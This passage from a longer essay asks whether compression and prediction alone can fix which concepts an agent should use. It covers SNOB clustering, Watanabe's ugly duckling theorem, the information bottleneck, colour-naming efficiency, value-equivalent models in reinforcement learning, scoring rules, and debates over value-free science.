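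As before, knowing an animal's half saves 0.531 bits on each answer that depends on it. Less one bit for the label, the first division saves about 4.3 bits per animal on its ten answers, and the second about 14.9 on its thirty. The totals for a hundred animals are:

| Categories | Labels | Attribute values | Frequencies and proportions | Total (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4,000 | 133 | 4,130 |
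| Two classes, by the first division | 100 | 3,469 | 229 | 3,800 |
| Two classes, by the second division | 100 | 2,407 | 229 | 2,740 |
| Four classes | 200 | 1,876 | 381 | 2,460 |

If SNOB may use only two classes, it should now use the second division and drop the one that was best for the original table, even though the animals and the answers to the first ten questions are the same. With no limit, four classes are best, and they keep both divisions. The list of attributes therefore matters most to an agent that can have only a few concepts. But even an agent with no limit needs the thirty new columns to find the second division, because the first ten contain no trace of it.

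Adding attributes can also hide a category. Suppose the new columns record coin tosses unrelated to the animals. SNOB encodes every frequency separately for each class, which takes about 2.3 more bits per column with two classes than with one. About 175 such columns would cancel the 400 bits saved by the original division, and SNOB would report a single class until it had data on more animals.

Duplicate attributes cause a different problem. If someone enters one of the original ten attributes in five identical columns, sorting the animals by that attribute alone saves 6.9 bits per animal, compared with 6.4 for the original division. SNOB counts the copies as separate evidence because it treats attributes as independent within a class. A code that allowed for correlations would record the attribute once and need no further bits for the copies. This correction does not apply to the thirty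 attributes about diet and behaviour, because they are different facts.

### The ugly duckling

The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that if we count all attributes instead of choosing among them, any two things are equally similar. He called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because it implies that an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

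Four animals are enough for the proof: a trout, a salmon, a dolphin and a horse. A predicate is anything that is either true or false of each animal, and two predicates count as one if they are true of exactly the same animals. Each animal can be in or out, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 predicates. A predicate that the trout and the salmon share must include both of them, which leaves two free choices, whether to include the dolphin and whether to include the horse. They therefore share 2 × 2 = 4 predicates. The same reasoning applies to any other pair, such as the trout and the horse:

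| True of the trout and the salmon | True of the trout and the horse |
|---|---|
| is a fish | is a trout or a horse |
| lives in water | is not a salmon |
| is not a dolphin | is not a dolphin |
| is an animal | is an animal |

With n different kinds of thing, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² predicates. For example, ten yes/no attributes define 1,024 kinds of animal, and any two of these share 2¹⁰²² predicates, whether they differ in one attribute or in all ten.

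Although Wallace and Boulton compare each thing with a class and never measure the similarity of two things, the theorem still affects their method. Suppose SNOB's table had a column for each of the sixteen predicates. Exchanging the salmon and the horse would only rearrange the columns, so grouping the trout with the salmon and the dolphin with the horse would give a message exactly as long as grouping the trout with the horse and the dolphin with the salmon. SNOB can give one grouping a shorter message than another of the same size only because somebody left out most of the possible columns.

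Watanabe concluded that we must give some predicates more weight than others, and that the weights come from outside logic. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treats the ugly duckling and Goodman's grue emeralds as examples of one kind of relativity, which comes from logic and language. The essay *The Foundations of Cognitive Relativity* (1991) goes further and argues that concepts must merge with evaluation, guided by values that change with the occasion. But it also holds that science has in practice developed along a single path, without arbitrary choices.

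In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson shows that it is hard to find a rule that excludes predicates such as "is a trout or a horse" for not being genuine properties. If we count every predicate that is true of something, we exclude only the one that is true of nothing, and every pair of animals still shares four. If we count only the most specific predicates, such as "is a trout", no two different animals share any, so all pairs are equally unlike. The philosopher David Armstrong allowed properties joined by "and" but not by "or". However, "red" is equivalent to "red, or both red and square", which joins two properties by "or". Blumson shows that Armstrong's rules leave each thing with only one property.

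Blumson therefore prefers to keep all the predicates and weight them. Goodman thought the weights reflect importance to people, while David Lewis thought some properties are objectively more natural than others. Blumson leaves open what the weights measure and asks how logic can constrain them. For example, a predicate made with "or" should weigh no more than either of its parts. This rule limits the weight of "trout or horse", but it also limits the weight of "fish", because "fish" is equivalent to "trout or salmon" among these four animals.

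Program length is one possible source of weights that doesn't depend on anyone's interests. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (Imafuku, 2025) treats each predicate as a program that lists the things it is true of, and gives shorter programs more weight. In one version, the weights are those of the universal prior. The distance from the trout to another animal depends on what share of the total weight of the trout's predicates belongs to predicates also true of that animal. If the share is a half for the salmon and a sixteenth for the horse, the salmon is 1 bit away and the horse is 4. If all predicates have equal weight, the trout shares four of its eight predicates with every other animal, so every distance is 1 bit, as Watanabe's theorem implies.

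As with green and grue, these weights depend on the reference machine. On a machine with "trout or horse" as a primitive, the trout could be nearer to the horse than to the salmon.

In practice people rely on judgement. 37steps, a website about pattern recognition, explains that researchers could add every combination of their original features, but their programs would then fit chance patterns. They usually keep the original list or add a few simple combinations, so they need somebody with a good idea of which features to choose. That person's choice may be based on evidence. For example, a zoologist may measure teeth because teeth have been a good guide to diet in other animals. But the zoologist could learn this only from earlier records that included teeth.

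### Could the agent predict everything it observes?

A defender of the value-free proposal can reply that the agent should predict everything that reaches its sensors and build its own attributes from the raw data, so nobody has to list them. This removes much of the human selection. Vision networks, for example, start from pixels rather than from chosen measurements such as jaw length. If seals of one kind hold their heads differently, a network can learn this even if no zoologist thought to record it.

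But the sensors then determine how much each kind of observation counts. A camera that takes 25 pictures a second, each with a million pixels at 8 bits per pixel, produces 200 million bits per second. A microphone that takes 16,000 readings a second at 16 bits each produces 256,000. An agent that minimises total code length could therefore shorten its code far more with concepts for sights than with concepts for sounds. If an engineer doubled the camera's resolution in both directions, the camera would produce four times as many bits, even though nothing on the beach had changed.

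Much of a raw camera stream may be noise. If the last bit of every pixel is random, a million-pixel picture contains a million bits that no concept can compress. Like extra decimal places in the skull measurements, these bits don't affect the comparison between ontologies.

Texture affects which concepts an agent learns, because texture is partly predictable. Suppose a better concept of ripples saves 0.01 bits on each of a picture's million dots, or 10,000 bits in total. Distinguishing two kinds of seal saves 0.1 bits on each of the 2,000 dots that show the seal, or 200 bits. An agent with room for both concepts would learn both, but if it had room for only one, it would learn about ripples, even if its task was to count seals.

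"Everything the agent observes" also depends on what the agent does. Suppose a distinction between two kinds of lake fish takes 100 bits to describe and saves half a bit per fish. An angler who has caught 500 lake fish saves 250 bits and should adopt it. An angler who prefers the river and has caught only 50 lake fish saves 25 bits and should not. Both apply the same neutral rule to everything they have seen, but they have seen different things because they prefer different kinds of fishing. They would agree if they pooled their records, as long as at least one of them had gone to the lake.

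If an agent could also choose its actions to make its record short, it could do very well by staring at a blank wall. The value-free proposal doesn't recommend this, because it only ranks ontologies for a given record, not the records an agent could seek. We could instead ask the agent to predict what it would observe under every possible course of action. It would then need to decide how much weight to give each course, since a concept that helps at the lake may be useless on the river. Equal weights would not be neutral either, because the result would depend on how finely we divided the courses. For example, "go to the lake" could count as one course, or as two if we split it into "go to the north shore" and "go to the south shore".

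Finally, someone has to turn events into a sequence of symbols. Neth notes that the state of the stock market, for example, can be written as 0s and 1s in many ways, and that predictions will depend on which way is chosen. He sets this worry aside because the choice of reference machine raises a more direct worry.

The worry is less serious when two encodings contain the same information, because a short program can convert one into the other and the invariance theorem then limits the difference in code length. It is much more serious when an encoding leaves information out. Suppose fifty birds visit Alice's feeder in a day of 1,000 minutes, all at random times within the first 250. If she writes one symbol per visit, the times are lost and the concept of morning saves nothing, unless different birds come at different hours. If she writes one symbol per minute, including "no bird", recording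 when the visits happened takes about 286 bits a day without the concept of morning and 180 with it. Whether compression gives Alice a reason to have the concept therefore depends on which record she keeps, even though she may think of both as records of the same events.

### Chosen questions, objective answers

A defender can concede all of this and still hold that the important part of the proposal survives, because although aims may determine which question an agent asks, which concepts answer it best is a matter of fact. *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* takes this position. Davis accepts that the clusters an agent finds depend on which properties it attends to. Dolphins cluster with fish on properties suited to living in water, such as fins and a streamlined body, and with mammals on others. The sailors' category was a good guide to a dolphin's shape but a bad guide to how dolphins reproduce,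 since 97% of known fish species lay eggs and dolphins bear live young.

On this view, people with different aims can still correct each other. In the example of the hundred animals, a zoologist interested in skulls and another interested in behaviour will choose different pairs of classes. But both can calculate how many bits each division saves, and neither can make the second division useful for predicting skulls by wanting it to be. Davis illustrates the limit with maps. A political map may leave out all mountains because its users want to know about borders. Leaving Mount Everest off a map of physical geography because one's sister died climbing it would be quite different.

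Davis also argues that nobody can redraw a category for other reasons and still predict as well as before. Suppose things come in two equally common kinds, and people call the first kind "Foos". Three measurements average 1, 2 and 3 for the first kind and 2, 4 and 6 for the second. Someone then widens "Foo" to cover both. If they really think in terms of the wider category, they will expect a Foo's second and third measurements to be about 3 and 4.5, which fits neither kind. If they see a first measurement of 2 and correctly predict 4 and 6, they are still using the narrower concept and have changed only the word.

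The study of Wisconsin anglers is some evidence for this reply, because the difference between the two groups disappeared when Medin and colleagues asked both to sort by habitat.

But the choice of question can almost entirely determine which category is best. Someone who wants to predict which fish anglers will throw back should use the category "garbage fish", and this is as objective as the best way to predict skull measurements. Every category is the best one for answering some question, if only the question of what belongs in it. "Trout or horse" is the ideal concept for an agent that has to predict whether an animal is one of the two. So the reply can show that a category is wrong for a given question, but it can't rule out any category altogether.

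Davis can also criticise the questions, by preferring categories that predict many properties over those that predict few. In his example, a third of all jobs have complex tasks, high pay, authority and a grand title, and the rest have none of these. A job's title gives 0.92 bits of information about its pay, enough to determine it completely. Companies then give grand titles to half of the other jobs and change nothing else. The title now gives only 0.25 bits about pay, so "vice president" is a much less useful category for anyone looking for work.

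To apply this test, someone has to decide which properties to count. The boss in Davis's story points out that the new title does predict what appears on the employee roster and the business cards. One could add the sign on the door and the signature on every email, and "vice president" would then predict more properties than it fails to predict. Pay, authority and complex work also always go together in the example, so we can't exclude the roster, cards, sign and signature just because they all copy a single fact. Job seekers give more weight to pay than to business cards because they want to be paid.

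## What decides what an agent with limited memory leaves out?

Two agents that observe the same things can still form different concepts if neither has room to remember everything, because what each should leave out depends on which mistakes matter most to it.

Minimum description length avoids this problem because its codes are lossless. The receiver of SNOB's message can restore every measurement in the table, whichever classes the sender used, so only the number of bits is left to compare. A lossy code doesn't restore the original exactly, and counting bits can't choose between lossy codes because a blank message is always the shortest. Someone also has to specify how bad each kind of error is. *The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016) points out that people often make this decision implicitly. For example, a program that shrinks photographs treats some features as essential and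 discards others.

### Rate and distortion

Shannon's rate-distortion theory describes the trade-off between memory and error. Let X be the original signal and X̂ the agent's summary of it. A distortion function d(x, x̂) gives the penalty for having x̂ in place of x. The rate is the mutual information I(X; X̂), the average number of bits of information that the summary gives about the original. The rate-distortion function is the lowest rate that keeps the average distortion within a limit D:

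R(D) = min I(X; X̂), over all summaries whose average distortion is at most D.

Suppose a forager records the cap colours of many mushrooms, each equally likely to be red or brown, and counts each wrong colour as one error. If the forager accepts an error rate of at most D, for D up to one half, the minimum memory per mushroom is R(D) = 1 − h(D) bits, where h(D) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability D. Recording every colour correctly takes one bit per mushroom, while accepting errors in 11% of cases reduces this to about half a bit, provided that the forager encodes the colours in long batches.

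This answer is exact once someone has chosen the distortion function, but the theory doesn't determine that function. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, call this the theory's main problem, because choosing a distortion function amounts to choosing which features of the signal to keep. Their method replaces it with a relevance variable Y, which the summary should help to predict. The best summary is the one that minimises

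I(X̂; X) − β I(X̂; Y).

The first term measures memory and the second measures information about Y. The number β sets how many bits of memory a bit about Y is worth. At β = 0 the best summary puts every signal into one group, and as β grows it makes finer distinctions. Putting a signal into a group has a penalty here too, the extra log loss from predicting Y with the group's forecast instead of the signal's own. This penalty follows from the formula, so Tishby and colleagues did not have to assume it.

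"The Information Bottleneck Method" has to assume Y, the variable the summary should preserve information about, and its example of recorded speech shows how the choice of Y changes what is left out. If Y is the words, the summary can be a transcript, which takes far fewer bits than the sound. If Y is the speaker's identity, the summary should keep the qualities of the voice and can drop most of the words. According to the paper, there is also no single right trade-off between memory and relevant information, so someone has to choose β, which sets that trade-off.

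### One bit per mushroom

Suppose the forager has room for one bit about each mushroom and can store either its cap colour or whether it is poisonous. Half of the caps are red and half brown, one mushroom in a hundred is poisonous, and colour is unrelated to poison. Colour carries 1 bit of information. Poison carries only 0.08 bits on average, because a guess of "safe" is nearly always right. The payoff is 1 for eating a safe mushroom, −1,000 for eating a poisonous one, and 0 for leaving a mushroom.

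| What the forager stores | Remaining log loss over both facts | Average gain per mushroom |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.08 | 0 |
| Colour | 0.08 | 0 |
| Poison | 1.00 | 0.99 |

A forager who minimises log loss over both facts stores colour, which doesn't help with deciding what to eat. Eating a mushroom of either colour yields 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01 on average, so a forager who knows only the colour should eat none and gains nothing. A forager who stores whether each mushroom is poisonous can eat only the safe ones and gain an average of 0.99 per mushroom found.

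A more efficient code doesn't solve the problem. Given 1,000 bits for a thousand mushrooms, the forager could compress the record of poison to about 81 bits and use the other 919 for colours. That would leave 81 colours unrecorded, for a log loss of 81 bits. Storing all the colours and nothing about poison would give the same loss, so log loss no longer favours colour but still gives the forager no reason to record poison.

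With one bit for each mushroom, the information bottleneck keeps colour if Y includes both colour and poison, but keeps poison if Y is poison alone. A dyer who collects caps and never eats them would want colour. The dyer and the forager can therefore agree on every probability and still need different concepts. The conflict would disappear if both had room for about 1.08 bits per mushroom.

### Colour words

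Colour vocabularies are lossy codes too, because people can see far more colours than they have common words for. In *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) tested whether languages divide up colour efficiently by the standard of the information bottleneck. They used a survey in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies had named 330 coloured chips, and added data for English. The signal is the colour a speaker has in mind, the summary is the word, and Y is the actual colour. They placed colours in a space where the distance between two nearby colours roughly matches how different they look to people.

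The languages came close to the theoretical optimum, with an average shortfall of 0.18 bits. To check that this wasn't true of almost any vocabulary, Zaslavsky and colleagues made 39 variants of each language by shifting all its categories around the range of hues. The real language did better than all its variants in 93% of cases. Small differences in β explained much of the variation between languages, with more categories appearing as β rose. But the theory wrongly predicts that yellow is among the first categories to appear, whereas languages with few colour words mainly have terms for black, white and red.

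These results are good evidence that efficient compression shapes people's categories. But the calculation requires an assumption about how often speakers need to mention each colour. Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated these frequencies from the naming data and used the same ones for every language, leaving differences between cultures for later work. When they assumed instead that speakers need to mention every colour equally often, the average shortfall rose to 0.24 bits.

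*What we talk about when we talk about colors* (Twomey, Roberts and colleagues, 2021) estimates how often people need to mention each colour, separately for 130 languages. Speakers had also picked the best example of each colour term, such as the reddest red. The paper argues that in an efficient vocabulary, this example lies at the average of the colours the term covers, weighted by how often people need to mention them. The researchers could therefore work backwards from the best examples to the needs.

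Averaged over all the languages, speakers needed some colours, such as bright yellows and reds, up to 36 times as often as others, such as blue-green pastels and browns. The colours of ripe fruit that primates eat were among those needed often. Needs also differed between languages. Speakers of Waorani in Ecuador needed white and medium blues more often than average, and yellows and greens less often. Speakers of Martu-Wangka in Australia needed pinks, medium reds and light greens more often, and blues and dark purples less often. A typical language differed from the average almost as much as the average differed from equal need for every colour.

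Twomey and colleagues then used the estimated needs to predict which chips each word covers, and compared the predictions with what speakers had shown in a separate experiment. For 84% of the 110 languages tested, the predictions were significantly better than those that assumed equal needs. The estimates rely on the theory that vocabularies are efficient, since nobody counted how often speakers mention each colour.

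The needs may come from the environment, from what people want to talk about, or from both. Needs were somewhat more similar between languages spoken near each other or in the same type of ecological region, but sharing a language family made no detectable difference. Societies may also differ in how precise they need to be. *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* suggests that industrialised societies may need to distinguish similar shades because their goods come in so many colours.

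In these studies, "need" means frequency, not importance. A vocabulary that was efficient in this sense might have no word for a rare shade, even if that shade marked a deadly mushroom. One could add the danger to the distortion function, but then the calculation would depend on how much people want to avoid being poisoned.

### Concepts built around utility

Some researchers include an agent's aims in the calculation on purpose. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, start from a value-free method called causal feature learning. It groups causes that give every effect the same probability, and it groups effects that are equally likely whatever the cause. They use invented figures for smoking and age at death to show what can go wrong:

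| Habit | Before 50 | 50–69 | 70–89 | 90 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes Marlboro | 2.6% | 25% | 69.8% | 2.6% |
| Smokes another brand | 2.4% | 25% | 70.2% | 2.4% |
| Doesn't smoke | 0.1% | 5% | 94.8% | 0.1% |

The value-free method treats the brands as different causes because of differences of less than half a percentage point. It also puts dying before 50 and dying after 90 in the same category, because the two are equally likely under each habit.

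Kinney and Watson add a utility function, which scores how much the agent wants each combination of habit and age at death. Their method groups two effects only if the agent values them equally, so early and late death stay separate. It groups causes by whether they are the agent's best option. With Kinney and Watson's utilities, not smoking has an expected utility of about 1,947, against 1,772 for Marlboro and 1,729 for other brands, so both kinds of smoking go into one "not best" category.

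This rule for causes can discard too much. An agent that couldn't quit smoking would want to know which brand was better for it, but the rule merges the brands. The algorithm Kinney and Watson use in practice discards less, because it groups options by how similar their expected utilities are.

Kinney and Watson also applied both methods to 13,140 weeks of wind and sea-temperature records from the equatorial Pacific. The value-free method found four wind patterns, including those that bring El Niño and La Niña. They then gave their method the preferences of an agent that strongly wants sea temperatures near 26°C. It found only one distinct pattern, an extreme form of the westerly wind that brings El Niño.

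Kinney and Watson consider the objection that such a method only reflects the agent's interests. They reply that scientific discovery is itself directed at goals. Those interests also have less influence than the objection implies, because the data still determine which winds bring which temperatures.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial which actions bring reward, has a similar approach. Such a program may build a model that predicts the consequences of its actions. Researchers usually fit the model by maximum likelihood, which is the same as minimising log loss on what the program observes. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ask only that the model be right about what matters for planning. Let π be a policy and v a function that gives each state a number, such as the reward the program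 can expect from there on. The Bellman operator T updates these numbers by looking one step ahead:

(T_π v)(s) = average of [r + γ v(s′)].

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount on future rewards. Two models are value equivalent if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in a given set. Suppose a forager's model wrongly predicts that every cap will be brown but predicts poison correctly. It is value equivalent to the true model for policies and functions that ignore colour, but not once we add enough policies and functions that depend on colour.

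Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and functions reduces the number of equivalent models until only a perfect model of the environment remains. An agent prepared for every possible aim would therefore need to model everything. They also prove that maximum likelihood can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when the agent has enough capacity for one. In two small tasks, navigating four rooms and catching a falling object, agents with value-equivalent models did better than agents with maximum-likelihood models. The advantage was largest when the models had the least capacity.

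In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) relax the requirement further, requiring only that the model give the right long-run value for each policy. Even when this must hold for every policy, many different models qualify, and planning with any of them leads to the best policy. Features that don't affect rewards, such as the background of a picture, can behave in any way in the model. Grimm and colleagues also show that MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, can be understood as learning a model of roughly this kind. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), researchers train MuZero's model only to predict rewards, values and choices of action, not what the next state looks like.

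Even a criterion based on reward can favor the wrong model if it is poorly designed. Suppose a path leads to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, with equal probability. A model that predicts 0 or 10 at random has the right average, but its mean squared error is 50 because its guess is wrong half the time. A model that always predicts 7 has the wrong average but a mean squared error of only 29. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, prove that training losses like MuZero's have this flaw when a model makes random predictions. They correct the loss used to train the model by subtracting the variance of the model's predictions. In this example, the first model's score falls to 25 and the second's stays at 29, so the model with the right average now has the better score.

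Some agents don't have enough memory even for a value-equivalent model. In *Deciding What to Model*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2022) use rate-distortion theory to find an approximate one. They can look for either the simplest model that keeps the loss of reward within a limit or the best model that fits within the agent's capacity.

### Is log loss a neutral default?

Concepts designed for one aim may be useless for another. A forager who has recorded only whether each mushroom is poisonous would have to inspect them all again before selling the red caps to dyers. A defender of the value-free proposal can therefore recommend log loss as a default for agents that don't yet know what they will want. The agent would predict as well as it could under log loss, and its aims would affect only how it used the forecasts.

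Log loss is one of many proper scoring rules, which are loss functions that give forecasters no reason to misreport their probabilities. Another is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Both are strictly proper, which means the true probabilities score better on average than any other forecast. An agent with enough memory to store the true probabilities can therefore use any strictly proper rule. The choice of rule matters when the agent's memory limits it to imperfect forecasts.

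Some properties do single out log loss. When there are at least three possible outcomes, it is essentially the only proper scoring rule that depends solely on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (2014) derives it from the requirement that, roughly, a clue's measured benefit must not increase when someone recodes the outcomes without losing anything the clue is informative about.

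That requirement is reasonable for a measure of information, but it implies that swapping the names of two outcomes can't change what a clue is worth. Suppose that 99% of mushrooms were poisonous and 1% were safe, instead of the reverse. Knowing which were poisonous would still save 0.08 bits per mushroom, but the forager's gain from it would fall from 0.99 to 0.01. So the argument for log loss assumes that it doesn't matter which outcome is dangerous.

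Another defence is that log loss covers every possible decision. For a yes/no event, many decisions are choices to act if the probability is above some threshold c. The forager, for example, should leave a mushroom if the probability of poison is above 1 in 1,001. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes Mark Schervish's theorem that practically every proper scoring rule is a weighted sum of the losses from such decisions. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) explains that the Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while log loss weights them by 1/(c(1 − c)), which grows without limit as c approaches 0 or 1.

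The Brier score gives equal weight to equal steps in probability. Log loss instead gives equal weight to equal ratios of odds, so the range from 1:1 to 2:1 counts as much as the range from 1,000:1 to 2,000:1. Either weighting can look neutral, but because they differ, the two rules can disagree about which of two forecasters is better.

Suppose two forecasters judge a thousand mushrooms, ten of them poisonous. The cautious forecaster gives every mushroom a 1% chance of being poisonous. The bold one is certain, correctly, that six particular mushrooms are poisonous, and gives each of the others a one in ten million chance.

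| | Cautious | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| Total log loss | 81 | 93 |
| Total Brier score (lower is better) | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| Forager's gain if a poisonous mushroom costs 1,000 | 0 | −3,010 |
| Forager's gain if a poisonous mushroom costs 2 | 970 | 982 |

Log loss ranks the cautious forecaster above the bold one, which is right for a forager who could die. The Brier score reverses that ranking, which is right if the forager risks only a stomach ache. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) proves that every decision problem has an equivalent proper scoring rule, in which the score is whatever would be gained by making the best decision for the reported probabilities. Choosing a scoring rule is therefore much like choosing which decisions to prepare for.

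Log loss gives some protection to agents that don't know their aims. Let S be the size of the range from the most an agent could lose to the most it could gain by choosing one option over another. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, implies that if the agent's forecasts are on average ε bits worse than the best ones, it gives up an average of at most about S × √(0.35ε) per decision. When S is 2 and the forecasts are 0.08 bits worse, that limit is 0.33. For the original forager, S is 1,001, so the limit for the same 0.08 bits is about 167 per mushroom, far more than the 0.99 that the forager loses by never eating one.

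## Are the choices that remain value judgements?

An agent that uses log loss because it does not yet know its aims has still chosen a loss function. Compression and prediction also need a reference machine or a list of class shapes, a way to break predictive ties, and a set of observations. Philosophers of science have long argued about similar choices in research when debating the value-free ideal, which holds that non-epistemic values should play no part in justifying scientific claims. Most people on both sides accept that such values may help decide what to study and which experiments are ethical.

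### The sturgeon and the mosquito

Ludwig rejects the ideal. He argues that the truth of a scientific statement often depends on the choice of ontology, just as the number of tiger species in a zoo depends on how "species" is defined, and that this choice often depends on non-epistemic values. He concludes that the truth of scientific statements often depends on those values too, and that scientists can't evaluate such statements without them.

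One of his cases is the Alabama sturgeon, a critically endangered fish found only in a small part of the lower Alabama River. Recognising it as a separate species would put it on the US Endangered Species List, and an industry group along the river strongly opposed that protection. The political, scientific and legal struggle over its status lasted until a lawsuit in 2000 secured its protection.

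Ludwig sees no good reason to exclude practical concerns from such choices. Epistemic values usually take priority because they help us reach truths. But if several ontologies are correct, we can reach truths with any of them, so the aim of reaching truths gives us no reason to prefer one.

A defender can reply that biologists need only report which definitions of a species the sturgeon meets. Lawmakers can then choose which definition the law should use, and nobody's interest in the river affects whether the report is true. Ludwig agrees that scientists can sometimes work this way, but not always. There are too many possible definitions to consider, and each contains terms that also need defining. Researchers also need a definition before they know what data to collect. For example, early research on domestic violence concentrated on white middle-class households, and critics charge that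 its definitions led researchers to collect data that left out the experiences of African American women. Later analysts could not recover those experiences by applying a different definition to the same data.

Values can also influence what scientists want to explain. Defining species by interbreeding allowed biologists to separate two kinds of *Anopheles* mosquito that look alike, which helped explain the distribution of malaria in Europe. Ludwig points out that this success impresses us because we care about human disease. The shortest description of a table of the mosquitoes' body measurements might use only one class, while the shortest description of a table that also recorded malaria might use two. Caring about malaria gives people a reason to add that column, but whether two classes then shorten the description depends on the mosquitoes.

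### Watching and intervening

Danks (2015), in *Goal-dependence in (scientific) ontology*, also argues that the best ontology varies, but without relying on non-epistemic values. Two theories of the same domain, he says, could each be best for some reasonable scientific goal and yet posit incompatible ontologies. One such goal is to predict a quantity from what we observe, and another is to predict it after we intervene to change something. His case studies are simulated causal systems and research on how to divide the ocean into regions.

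Suppose Alice can keep track of only one thing that might help her predict starlings. Starlings come on 80% of the days when there are sparrows and 20% of other days, because both birds follow the same insects. She also tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to put out suet. Starlings come on 60% of the days with suet and 40% of the days without. If there are sparrows on half of the days, knowing about them leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the starlings, and knowing about the suet leaves 0.97. Sparrows are therefore more useful for forecasting. But chasing the sparrows away would not affect the starlings, whereas putting out suet every day would bring them on 60% of days instead of 50%.

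Both goals are about getting things right, so an agent with only epistemic values would still have to choose between them. One could combine them into a single score, but Danks knows of no concrete proposal for this and no clear grounds for any particular weighting. He expects the weights to vary with context and domain. Alice could avoid the choice if she had room for both concepts. Having room would not be enough if the best theories for the two goals were incompatible, although she could still use each theory for its own purpose.

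An agent's practical aims can supply the weights. For example, someone who wants more starlings has a reason to care about interventions. But the weights can also come from elsewhere. A student might concentrate on forecasting because the teacher set that exercise, and we couldn't infer the student's own moral or political views from that.

### Four relations between values and choices

People who disagree about whether a choice is "value-laden" may mean different things by it. Ward (2021), in *On "Value-Laden" Science*, distinguishes four relations: values can motivate a choice, justify it, cause it or be affected by it. Ward, in *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, gives the example of Peter, who becomes a vegetarian only to fit in with his vegetarian friends. Preventing animal suffering helps justify his decision but doesn't motivate it. A value can also cause a choice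 without being the chooser's motive. In another example, a mother who wants to save money lists the ten cheapest dogs at a shelter, and her son picks the cutest one on the list.

Suppose a laboratory that classifies seals measures the length of its programs in Python, and also decides to record where each seal breeds. Values could bear on these two choices as follows:

| Relation | Measuring programs in Python | Recording where seals breed |
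|---|---|---|
| Values motivate the choice | The staff want to save time | The staff want to protect seals |
| Values justify the choice | Saving time is a good reason to use a familiar language | Protecting seals is a good reason to find out where they breed |
| Values cause the choice | The staff know Python because their university wanted graduates to find jobs | A funder that cares about conservation requires the records |
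| The choice affects things people value | Only if another language would lead to different decisions about seals | Protection may depend on which groups the records reveal |

In a real case like that of the funder, the US National Institutes of Health adopted a policy in 2015 that encourages researchers to analyse their data by sex. It was concerned that biomedical research had neglected female organisms. Ward notes that a concern for equality causes the choices of scientists who follow this guidance, even if they do not share the concern or know about it.

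Justification matters most for the value-free proposal, because the proposal is about what makes an ontology the right one. Saving time justifies using Python, but it isn't a reason to think the resulting classes are correct. If another language gave different classes, the laboratory would need some other reason to prefer its own. Similarly, wanting to protect seals justifies asking where they breed, but it doesn't justify any particular answer. The two choices differ in how they affect the laboratory's concepts. With enough data, the laboratory would reach the same classes in another language, but without the breeding records it might never form the concept of a breeding population.

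A choice of observations can also be unfair. In *Objectivity, Value-Free Science, and Inductive Risk*, Hoyningen-Huene (2023) imagines a demonstration by 10,000 people, 100 of whom riot. A report almost entirely about the rioters may contain only true sentences, but it isn't objective, because its selection of facts is one-sided. Similarly, most of the skulls SNOB classified were male, so its classes would mislead anyone who took them as a guide to fur seals in general.

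We can criticise such a selection without appealing to anyone's aims by comparing it with the population that people use it to describe. But somebody must first choose the population and the features to compare. For example, a sample with the right proportions of males and females might still contain no information about breeding.

### The missing premise

Even if code length doesn't settle which ontology to use, it doesn't follow that values must. Ward calls arguments of this form "inevitability arguments". They need the further premise that only non-epistemic values can decide what the evidence and epistemic values leave open. As a general claim, this is doubtful, because one could decide by tossing a coin.

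Alice could toss a coin to decide whether to describe her lamps by A and B or by A and C. The philosopher P. D. Magnus objects that deciding to toss a coin is itself a practical decision. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between two restaurants, for example, wants lunch and doesn't want to spend long deciding.

Ward finds that the force of this exchange depends on which relation between values and choices we mean. If Alice chooses A and C over A and B by tossing a coin, no value needs to motivate that choice, though values may have caused her to use a coin. The choice will still affect, for example, how a helper who thinks in terms of A and C interprets her instructions. Alice avoids appealing to values only because she has given up on justifying the option the coin picks. Even if values justify using the coin, we would need another argument to show that they also justify the result.

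Giving up on justification is reasonable when there is no reason of any kind to prefer one option, as when two options predict exactly equally well and have the same consequences. It would be reckless for the forager who can store only one bit per mushroom, because the forager has an excellent practical reason to record whether a mushroom is poisonous rather than what colour it is.

The forager's case suggests that two conditions together could supply the missing premise. The options must have foreseeably different consequences for things people care about, and the chooser must be responsible for those consequences. In the argument from inductive risk, both conditions are premises about scientists' choices. Brown, in *For Values in Science*, defends the philosopher Heather Douglas's version, in which scientists have the same moral responsibilities as everyone else and so ought to consider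 the predictable consequences of their errors. Weighing non-epistemic consequences, such as harm to patients, requires non-epistemic values. Brown accepts that this version may give such values no role when nobody can foresee such consequences.

An agent has to use values to choose its concepts only if it is responsible for the consequences and can't deal with them later, when it decides what to do. The jeweller who feared ruin could keep the green machine and buy insurance, so that fear was no reason to adopt the grue machine.

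Defenders of the value-free ideal often say that scientists should report probabilities and let policymakers decide what risks to take. Brown gives several objections. A probability is itself uncertain, so scientists must decide when they have enough evidence to report it. They also make too many decisions earlier in their research to pass them all on, and these may carry different risks from the final decision. Cautious wording also makes a conclusion less useful to anyone who has to act, so scientists must decide how much usefulness to give up for certainty.

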